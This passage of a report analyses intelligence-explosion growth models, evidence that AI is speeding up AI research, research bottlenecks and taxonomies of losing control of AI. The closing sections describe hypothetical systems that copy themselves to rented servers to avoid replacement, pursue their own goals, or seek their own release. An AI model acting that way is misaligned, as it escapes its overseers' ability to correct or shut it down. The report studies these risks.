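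Growth like this is faster than exponential without being singular. With rounds of fixed length, all faster-than-exponential growth is of this kind, but continuous equations produce it only with a rather special formula. Moravec found that multiplying A by 1 + log A, instead of raising it to a power, gives a "double exponential" (an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially) rather than a singularity. Ord suggests this might happen if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of colleagues, which would make total progress proportional to A × log A. He adds that Kurzweil preferred this version because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

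*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates fully automating software research, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, and finds that this produces a singularity within six years. If Ord is right, the six years are best read as the time by which the model's equations must have stopped applying, probably because some step in the loop could not get any shorter.

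### What a true singularity needs

A singularity is still possible if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that ability has a singularity if and only if two things are true:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in ability add up to an infinite total.

He calls the first the "Zeno condition" because it allows infinitely many rounds in a finite time. It is met if each round takes half as long as the one before, but not if the rounds last one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. In that case the total time grows without limit, because the third and fourth rounds together last more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. The second condition is much easier to meet. It holds if ability rises by 1 in every round, and even if the gains shrink, as long as they shrink slowly enough.

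Neither condition can make up for the other, and Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years. There is never a singularity, because the rounds don't shorten quickly enough. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, very slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. The infinitely many rounds fit into about 100.6 years, so there is a singularity, but after 99 years A has only just passed 400. The first case is far more worrying for control.

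Ord also warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. In the example where A² is added every six months, A doubles more and more often, so its doubling time shrinks towards zero while its generation time stays at six months. Shrinking doubling times are a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but we can't use them to determine whether a singularity is coming.

### Solomonoff's series

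*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) presents one of the first models in which AI speeds up its own development. Ray Solomonoff expected the computing power that a dollar buys to double every four years while human computer scientists did the work. He reasoned that it would double in two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. As computing got cheaper, the same money would buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

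His equations reach infinity after 4.62, 11.11 or 21.51 years, depending on how much people spend on the machines. The highest spending is a hundred times the lowest, but it shortens the wait by less than a factor of five. He wrote that such infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and he claimed only that the artificial community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in about eleven years.

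The model's weakness is its assumption that twice as many researchers always make computing power double twice as often. This would be true only if chips got no harder to improve, but they have become much harder. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, made a similar assumption, that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, but called it "surely too optimistic" because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. He was surprised by how much he could weaken this assumption and still get a singularity. It remained even when computing power rose only with the square of knowledge, but disappeared when computing power rose in direct proportion to knowledge.

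In Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's idea, the first doubling of computer speed takes 24 months. Digital researchers running on the faster computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after that takes 6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit within 48 months.

Suppose, however, that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because making new chips takes time. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so after 46.5 months the machines are 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth would have taken about three weeks without the limit, but it takes a month, as does every later doubling, so growth is exponential from then on. At 48 months, when speed would have become infinite in the original series, it has risen 64-fold. Growth is still very fast, and a year after the limit first takes effect, the machines are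 131,072 times as fast as at the start.

### Four phases

Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might follow a similar course. He numbers its phases from zero:

0. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI does more and more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate itself climbs. Growth in this phase is faster than exponential.
2. The generation time can't fall any further. Growth is exponential again, at a machine's pace.
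3. Ability approaches some limit and levels off.

How dramatic this would be depends largely on how far the generation time can fall in phase 1. Ord points out that AI research contains many loops of very different lengths. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, while improving how a laboratory trains a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, in seconds. He expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if the slow parts stay as they are, for example if a system keeps rewriting its scaffold while the model inside stays the same.

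Chan and colleagues write that training the most advanced models can take three months or more. But laboratories can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient training would reach a given level of ability sooner. They say nobody knows how much time these workarounds can save. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times. This seems to me one of the more useful things a regulator could ask for, since generation times affect every forecast of speed and outsiders can't easily measure them.

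Phase 3 could begin at many different levels of intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't predict a chaotic system or win a hopeless position in a game. Below that level, a system could reach the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks, or of its training data, which contain little of what people find hard to put into words. It could also stall much earlier because of a flaw in the AI that began the process. Ord criticises the habit of assuming that an explosion stops only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treating the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Two explosions might also end at very different levels. The equation with a fixed p can't represent these limits, because its diminishing returns slow growth but never stop it. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1, but don't know how much progress would come first.

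### What would go to infinity?

The choice of units can make the same progress look exponential or linear, as with chess ratings. Ord shows that this choice matters less for singularities. If a quantity grows past every finite level by a certain date, its logarithm does too, so both measures have a singularity on that date. Researchers looking for a singularity don't have to decide which of the two is the true measure of ability.

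Other changes of measure do make a difference. Suppose a system fails at 40% of its tasks, and that share falls by ten percentage points a month. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 2.5 to 3.3, 5 and then 10, and after four months it is infinite. The system has only stopped making mistakes on this kind of task. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning an infinity that comes from how something is described and disappears when it is described differently.

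Ord thinks the same could happen with the time horizon, a widely used measure published by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still learn slowly from new experience, lack originality, or need far more computing power than another system doing the same work. Efficiency has the same limitation, because even unlimited computing might not help a system at tasks where nobody can check the answers automatically. A singularity in the equations above, which are about efficiency, therefore needn't produce a machine that is better than people at everything.

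### Why a record of growth can't settle it

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues forecast an infinite world population by extending a hyperbola they had fitted to two thousand years of data. Li and colleagues give the date on which the curve reached infinity as Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed without the forecast coming true. The curve fitted the data well for a very long time but did not reliably predict how the growth would end.

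In general, we can't tell from a record of past growth whether growth is singular, because that depends on what happens at every later level of ability, and the record covers only the levels already reached. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. Someone who knew only the equation with a fixed p would wrongly conclude from the same figures that p is above 1 and that a singularity must follow. Ord still counts increasing returns over some range as evidence for an explosion and decreasing returns as evidence against one, but the evidence is limited in both cases because returns can change later.

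Small errors also matter a lot near the threshold. With Moravec's starting values and a p of 1.01, the percentage growth rate rises by only 11% in the first ten years, while ability grows more than thirty-thousand-fold. An observer with noisy measurements would probably call this exponential growth, although the model reaches a singularity in year 100. When Li and colleagues average over a range of possible values of r above 1, the median wait for the singularity is 17.3 months, but the average is infinite because values barely above 1 delay it almost indefinitely.

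Li and colleagues also asked how soon an ideal observer could tell steady growth from accelerating growth. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both the original pace and exactly how much acceleration to look for. Suppose each improvement doubles ability, and p is 1.39 as before. By their formula, the observer needs at least six improvements to keep the chance of error at 5% in either direction. By then, at most a fifth of the expected 19 months remains. If each improvement is 5% instead, the observer needs roughly 45 but has about two-fifths of the time left, so smoother progress gives more warning. Real observers know far less. Even a successful test would show only that growth was accelerating, within a model in which acceleration always ends in a singularity.

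*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that new data may not be enough to bring experts who disagree about automated AI research together, because they start from different assumptions about how such research works. It concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

### Finite growth can still be too fast

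Faster AI progress could cause trouble well short of a singularity. Ord considers a case in which automation makes progress ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. Progress would not accelerate after the initial jump, and r could be well below 1 in the long run, but each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace. At that speed, AI would have advanced by more than thirty years' worth of ordinary progress in the time the EU took to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law.

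Li and colleagues model how early work on a safeguard must begin for it to be ready before the singularity. In their model, each step doubles ability. If a safeguard takes twelve months to set up and must be ready in time with 95% probability, work on it has to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Their illustration starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even work begun on the first day would be too late to meet that requirement.

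They also looked at moving AI researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share of them delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it, so a laboratory could keep a promise to devote a fixed fifth of its computing to safety and still reach the singularity. To slow growth to an exponential, the share has to keep rising, reaching 47% when AI ability is ten times its starting level and 85% when it is a thousand times that level.

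## How strong is the evidence for a fast takeoff today?

Most of the models above start when AI does all the research on its successors. No company has reached that point, but Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how close they are. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But writing code is only part of research, which also involves deciding what to try and working out what a disappointing result means.

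Anthropic's other measure covers more of its model research and development. As Tadepalli describes it, the company sorted this work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Between March and August 2026, the share that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks remain.

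OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out many steps of work by themselves, finish the jobs its researchers give them. In October they completed an estimated 46% of jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For jobs of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which jobs they hand over.

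People still supply nearly all the main ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of these researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

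### Tests and real work

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that rate held until mid-2028, the horizon would reach about a thousand hours, or six months of full-time work. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from an earlier estimate of the trend and also project a horizon of several months by mid-2028.

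AI agents do less well in real research than in tests. OpenAI's agents fail slightly more than half the time on jobs of two to four hours, which suggests a time horizon of about three hours or less, far below METR's figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that forecasters have greatly overestimated what AI can do at work. One reason is that tests need tasks a computer can mark, which tend to be tidier than ordinary jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 trial in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

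Naam also argues that time horizons at work are growing much more slowly than forecast. That holds at the 80% success rate he uses, but OpenAI's figures show fast growth at lower rates. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour jobs in October than on two-to-four-hour jobs in March. At these lower rates, the length of job they could handle more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had become better at picking suitable jobs.

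### Has progress sped up?

The best evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research comes from METR's eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

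Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall estimate that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace instead of 2. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

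Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who defended the removals by arguing that the details would show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important number in this debate.

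Staff surveys report much larger gains, but they deserve much less weight. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate these gains.

Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would not directly give the pace of progress, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips and experiments. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take about ten times the fourfold speed-up it then observed, or roughly forty times. These estimates differ eightfold, which makes it hard to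 predict how much the next improvement in AI assistants will speed up progress.

The doubling also doesn't appear everywhere. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about a sixth faster. Anthropic may be ahead, or its index may reward the kind of work at which its models improved most.

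If METR is right, AI is now speeding up AI research. For a software intelligence explosion, this feedback would have to keep accelerating the research without more chips or people. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for that, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### Diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions that could prevent or weaken an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time however clever the researchers are.

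The evidence on diminishing returns is the most developed. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r, the returns to research effort, from historical progress in three subfields of AI. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. The 90% intervals that Chan and colleagues quote are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

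The r of 1.386 in the growth models above comes from averages across these three subfields. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would become ten times as fast as today within nine doublings of software efficiency. Those doublings would take about 17 months if the first took 4.5 months, which is roughly today's pace.

Seventeen months is a little too long to count as a fast takeoff here, but the gains are very uneven. The last three doublings, an eightfold improvement, together take only about two months. A government that spent the first year deciding whether anything unusual was happening would have little time left to respond.

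The result depends heavily on r. If the first doubling took the same time but r were exactly 1, nine doublings would take a little over three years. If r were 0.8 (and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, were 1), they would take about six years, and each would take longer than the last. Software would still become 512 times as efficient in both cases, but institutions would have much longer to respond.

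There are good reasons to think the historical estimates of r are too high. AI laboratories acquired more researchers and far more chips at the same time, so improvements that look like products of research may have needed the extra chips. Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Tadepalli uses, suggests this effect is large. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and found that changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, while changes independent of scale contributed only 2.6. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would keep the gains it had already made but might find new ones much harder to get.

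Other errors push the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training and the tools that developers build around it. They also treat a smarter researcher as a fixed number of ordinary ones, which may understate what more capable AI would add. Ho and Whitfill also measured past research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each field. The central estimates are therefore a reason to take an explosion seriously, but not to expect one within any particular number of months.

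### Chips, data and waiting

A million AI researchers would propose experiments much faster than a laboratory could run them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run between 2 million and 200 million AI researchers, assuming each needs no more computing power than today's systems, but the chips running them couldn't run experiments at the same time.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether a shortage of chips would stop a software intelligence explosion. Their answer depends on how large experiments have to be. If researchers can learn enough from small ones, cheaper AI labour can partly make up for scarce chips. But if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that such an explosion can't happen.

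Better algorithms don't solve the problem in the second case. Suppose an informative experiment uses a hundredth of the computing of a full training run. A new algorithm that halves the computing needed for a given experiment also lets the laboratory train a model that is effectively twice as large, and the experiments needed to improve that model are twice as large too. The laboratory can therefore run only as many experiments as before, however many AI researchers it has.

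Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, but some discoveries may prove useful only at full scale. Epoch AI considers the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence for it shaky. OpenAI's researchers do seem to feel short of computing power. When the company asked what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers imply that researchers value a given share of their computing power more than the same share of their headcount.

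A shortage of data limits AI research less than it limits other fields. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. But developers increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and an AI that changes a training program can often measure whether the change helped. Biology offers fewer such shortcuts because researchers have to grow cells for their experiments. So AI could become very good at improving AI well before it becomes equally good at medicine.

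Training time is the friction with the least direct evidence. METR's report provides a little evidence, since it describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs finished in July, between August and September, and between September and October 2026. If each model did much of the work on the next, a new model every month or two would be a short generation time. The runs may have overlapped, though, and Anthropic may have started one before the previous model could contribute. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

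### The tasks that people still do

OpenAI's uneven success rates suggest why partial automation can speed up research less than expected. If AI cuts the time researchers spend on monitoring to almost nothing but can't reliably write inference code, they end up spending most of their time on inference code. Tadepalli's model of capability (which tasks AI can do) and efficiency (how much it does per chip) shows how much this could limit an intelligence explosion.

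On Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one kind of research work can replace another, a laboratory with unlimited AI labour for 90% of its tasks could produce at most about 370 times as much research as its human staff alone. If no kind of work could replace any other, the limit would be ten times. Raising this limit requires further improvements in capability. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, and the laboratory's chips can do as much work as its staff, total output can't exceed twice what the staff would produce alone, however many tasks AI learns, because the total amount of labour is fixed.

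Tadepalli therefore estimates a separate r, or return, for each kind of improvement, and an explosion needs both to be above 1. For efficiency, the calculation is:

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The first number is the annual growth rate of efficiency and the second that of research staff, both as continuous rates. They mean that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 a year and staff by about 2.4. For capability, what has to double is the ceiling on research output:

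capability return = (1.31 × 1.93 × 0.46) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

Here 1.93 is the annual growth rate of METR's time horizon, and 0.46 is the share of that growth due to better software instead of more computing power. The 1.31 describes how research work divides between short and long tasks, and implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The 0.39 reflects how hard it is for one kind of task to replace another. (The inputs are rounded, so multiplying them out gives a slightly different answer.)

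Both estimated returns are above 1, but the 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli rightly warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and on the model being correct.

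In this model, knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing how fast the time horizon grows would remove almost none, because capability is usually not what limits growth in the simulations. The time horizon is the most widely watched measure of AI progress, but METR's faster doubling time for it barely changes the model's answer. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten between sources. If only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale counted, the efficiency return would be about 0.1, and no explosion would follow.

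The model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips that run their experiments, so it can't capture Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck and may make an explosion look easier than it is. Two other simplifications could make an explosion look harder. In the model, an AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue is merely a more efficient worker, and AI never automates the last of the research. Other forecasts depend heavily on AI having such judgement and on full automation. Tadepalli had to combine growth rates from different periods, with staff numbers mostly from late 2022 onwards and the main efficiency data from April 2024 to November 2025.

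In *Past automation and future A.I.: How weak links tame the growth explosion* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply a very similar task model to economic growth. A weak link is a task that lags behind and holds back everything that depends on it. An economy has many, including building, nursing and moving goods, which cheap software can't quickly replace. AI research probably has fewer, because it is mostly done on computers. Weak links could restrain the growth of the whole economy for decades without preventing a rapid advance inside a few laboratories. They are therefore a stronger objection to forecasts that such an advance would transform everything else within months than to forecasts of the advance itself. Within AI research, how much they matter depends on how fast the share of work that only people can do is shrinking, which Tadepalli's capability return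 measures.

### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and most of the others were academics. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, who would have access to the resulting systems, and how to respond to the risks.

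Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally completes whole research cycles. They disagreed about what would happen after that and how soon. People at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics, which could reflect better information or company culture.

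The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found some of the invitees by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through personal recommendations. People who think the subject is silly were less likely to turn up in the search and probably less likely to accept.

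Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on deployment, half thought companies would keep systems capable of advancing AI research for their own use, while a fifth expected public release. The more common expectation has held up well. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was higher than the company's published figure of 1.7 times because it included unreleased models, so anyone following only the public models would have seen less of the change.

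### A sceptical case, one year on

El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI*, completed on 30 November 2025, makes a mostly empirical case against the intelligence explosion. It argues that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement in any system. It also argues that progress had followed smooth curves with no inflection point, that people had conceived every major advance, and that research was becoming more expensive when self-improving AI should have made it cheaper.

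The claim about the inflection point has held up least well. METR's findings at Anthropic contradict it, at least for that company, and it was already doubtful in 2025. Epoch AI's index had been rising by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI also found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, although mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

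El Louadi's graph could hardly have shown an acceleration, even if AI had begun to improve the software. El Louadi calculated the line of "observed" progress from the growth in training compute, using a known scaling law to work out how much models should have improved, instead of plotting test results. The line therefore reflects only the growth in compute.

The evidence on cost is also weaker than it looks. El Louadi compares annual spending with yearly gains on a multiple-choice test called MMLU. Spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores on that test can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top. Research is probably getting harder, as Thorstad argued using evidence from other fields, but that alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

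People still originate nearly every breakthrough, although Codex's contributions to GPT-6.2 Astra are early exceptions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor unaided, and METR found that the company's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant.

El Louadi concludes that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one. But for nearly all of that time, no machine could do any AI research, so Good's argument was untested. Systems that do a substantial share of the work have existed for a year or two at most. If a company handed almost all its research to AI and its progress did not accelerate, that would be much stronger evidence against an explosion.

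## What is the difference between deliberate and accidental loss of control?

People might lose control of AI because somebody wanted that to happen or because somebody made a mistake. Writers use "deliberate" in three senses. A person may mean to cause harm. A developer may build or release a system knowing it is dangerous but hoping nothing goes wrong. Or a machine may pursue a goal against its makers' wishes.

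Suppose a laboratory trains a system that fails a third of its safety tests. The managers release it anyway because a competitor is about to release something similar. Shortly before the engineers are due to replace the system, it copies itself to rented servers, and nobody can find all the copies. An investigator looking for malice would call this an accident. A court asking what the managers knew might call the release deliberate. An engineer studying the system might conclude that it escaped deliberately to avoid being replaced.

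Accordingly, "accidental" can mean that nobody wanted the harm, that nobody knew of the danger, or that the machine merely malfunctioned. This report calls a path to loss of control accidental if no person chose that outcome. By this definition, the loss of control in the laboratory story is accidental, even though the managers were reckless and the machine was pursuing a goal.

This definition doesn't excuse the managers. A commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads it as saying that much, perhaps most, of the risk comes from negligence, which lies between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replies that people often call something an accident and still blame someone for it, as they do with Boeing and the 737 MAX incidents.

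### Yampolskiy's matrix

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts dangerous systems by when they became dangerous, before or after deployment, and by what made them so. There are four causes, each of which can operate at either stage:

- **On purpose.** After deployment, a hacker reverses a sign in a medical system's objective, and it tries to cause as many cancers as possible instead of curing them.
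- **By mistake.** Before deployment, designers give the wrong weights to different parts of a system's objective, and it disregards human safety.
- **Environment.** After deployment, a cosmic ray flips the one bit of memory that kept the system friendly. Yampolskiy considers this extremely unlikely but not impossible.
- **Independently.** Before deployment, a simple "seed" AI improves itself again and again until it pursues its own goals instead of following the rules its makers built in.

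Good's intelligence explosion belongs in Yampolskiy's "independently" category. Yampolskiy thinks self-improvement is one of the most likely ways to reach superintelligence, but acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish between before and after deployment when a system keeps changing itself. He suggests asking instead whether the system has surpassed human ability yet.

The causes overlap too. Yampolskiy puts a machine that kills people to protect itself under mistakes, but one that uses up the Earth's resources to improve itself under independent causes. In both cases, the way people built the machine could explain its behaviour. He accepts that most problems fit several categories, and says he put each in the one where it was most likely to occur.

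His main conclusion is that AI built to be malevolent is the most dangerous kind, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of flaw. He adds that sceptics often dismiss the dangers of AI as side effects that may never appear, and that this reply fails when a system's makers want it to be dangerous. Both points are sound as claims about how bad malicious AI could be and whether it is possible, but neither shows that malice is the most likely cause of losing control. Few people want a machine that nobody can control, whereas any developer can make a mistake.

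### Whose intention?

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, started from Yampolskiy's matrix to classify 1,725 risks they had collected from 74 earlier frameworks. They first separated intent from cause, but their coders found "cause" too broad to apply, so they replaced it with "actor". A reviewer objected that this confused agents with tools, since people kill with guns but guns aren't actors. They then changed the term to "entity".

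The final scheme classifies risks by entity (whether a human or an AI causes the risk), intent (whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal), and timing (whether the risk occurs before or after deployment). Each part also has an "other" category for unclear or mixed cases.

Unlike Yampolskiy's matrix, this scheme separates a machine's intentions from a person's. In their first version, Slattery and colleagues classified everything in Yampolskiy's "independently" category as unintentional. In the final version, they coded 51% of the risks from AI pursuing its own goals as intentional acts by AI, and only 1% as intentional acts by humans. These risks don't exactly match the "independently" category, but coders went from classifying similar cases as mostly unintentional to mostly intentional once they could attribute intent to the AI.

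Across the collection, 35% of the risks are intentional, 35% are unintentional, and the rest are unclear or mixed. These figures describe what people have written about, not how often things go wrong. A single coder classified each risk, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would classify them the same way.

The scheme works less well for losses of control that have no obvious culprit. In one category, people delegate key decisions to AI and lose their autonomy as a result. The coders could not clearly attribute half of these risks to either humans or AI, and 48% had no clear intent. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from human decisions and machine behaviour together.

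### What the developers knew

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort dangerous deployments by what the developers did and knew. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if people couldn't stop it even by acting unanimously. Deploying such a technology would be a loss of control in the sense used here. Critch and Krueger concentrate on the cases that humanity would not survive, and classify them with a series of questions:

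1. Was no single team mainly responsible for the technology? If so, the cause is uncoordinated development.
2. If one team was responsible, did it fail to recognise that the technology would be prepotent?
3. If it recognised that, did it fail to recognise that the technology was misaligned?
4. If it recognised both dangers, did the deployment happen without its permission?
5. If the team gave permission, the deployment was voluntary.

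In Critch and Krueger's example of uncoordinated development, one group runs a powerful system that manages machine-learning work online but lacks a key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system finds and uses the algorithm and becomes unstoppable, though neither group built an unstoppable system. Yampolskiy also mentions AIs that are safe individually but dangerous together, and lists them under independent causes. In Critch and Krueger's example, however, the developers could have taken a precaution by assessing how published algorithms might combine.

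A system may be deployed without permission by mistake, which Critch and Krueger compare to a nuclear meltdown. Soldiers or terrorists may also steal and deploy it, or a running copy of the system may acquire the goal of being released and bring that about. The thieves act deliberately, but the deployment still counts as involuntary because the questions are about the developers.

Even voluntary deployment doesn't require malice. The developers might not care whether humanity survives, or somebody might persuade them with confusing moral arguments, which an AI could have written. In Critch and Krueger's malicious example, a military or terrorist organisation wrongly hopes to control the system and threaten its enemies with it. The organisation intends to do harm, but not to lose control. Most malicious users probably wouldn't want to lose control either, since a weapon they can't control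 is of little use to them. If malice did lead to loss of control, it would therefore usually be by mistake.

The yes-or-no questions about what developers recognised are less useful when the developers are unsure, which may be the most realistic case. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that their system is both unstoppable and misaligned, and deploy it anyway. They haven't overlooked the danger, but they haven't knowingly deployed a lethal system either.

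### Accident, misuse and structure

In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) report in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a straightforward technical accident.

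Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to argue that dividing AI risks into misuse and accident leaves out structure, the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. Technology can change this structure. On one disputed account of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war, even though the railways worked as intended and nobody needed to misuse them.

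We can test whether a risk is structural by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. Without the malicious user, a case of misuse might not have happened, and a more careful engineer might have prevented an accident. Under strong structural pressure, changing one person's behaviour would make little difference, because others would face the same incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what triggered the slide.

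The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns against treating structural risks as a separate category. Structure is a way of looking at risks, including accidents and misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. Similarly, in the hypothetical country that let AI take over its budgets and benefits, officials made every handover deliberately, to save money, but none of them chose to lose control.

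### Active and passive loss of control

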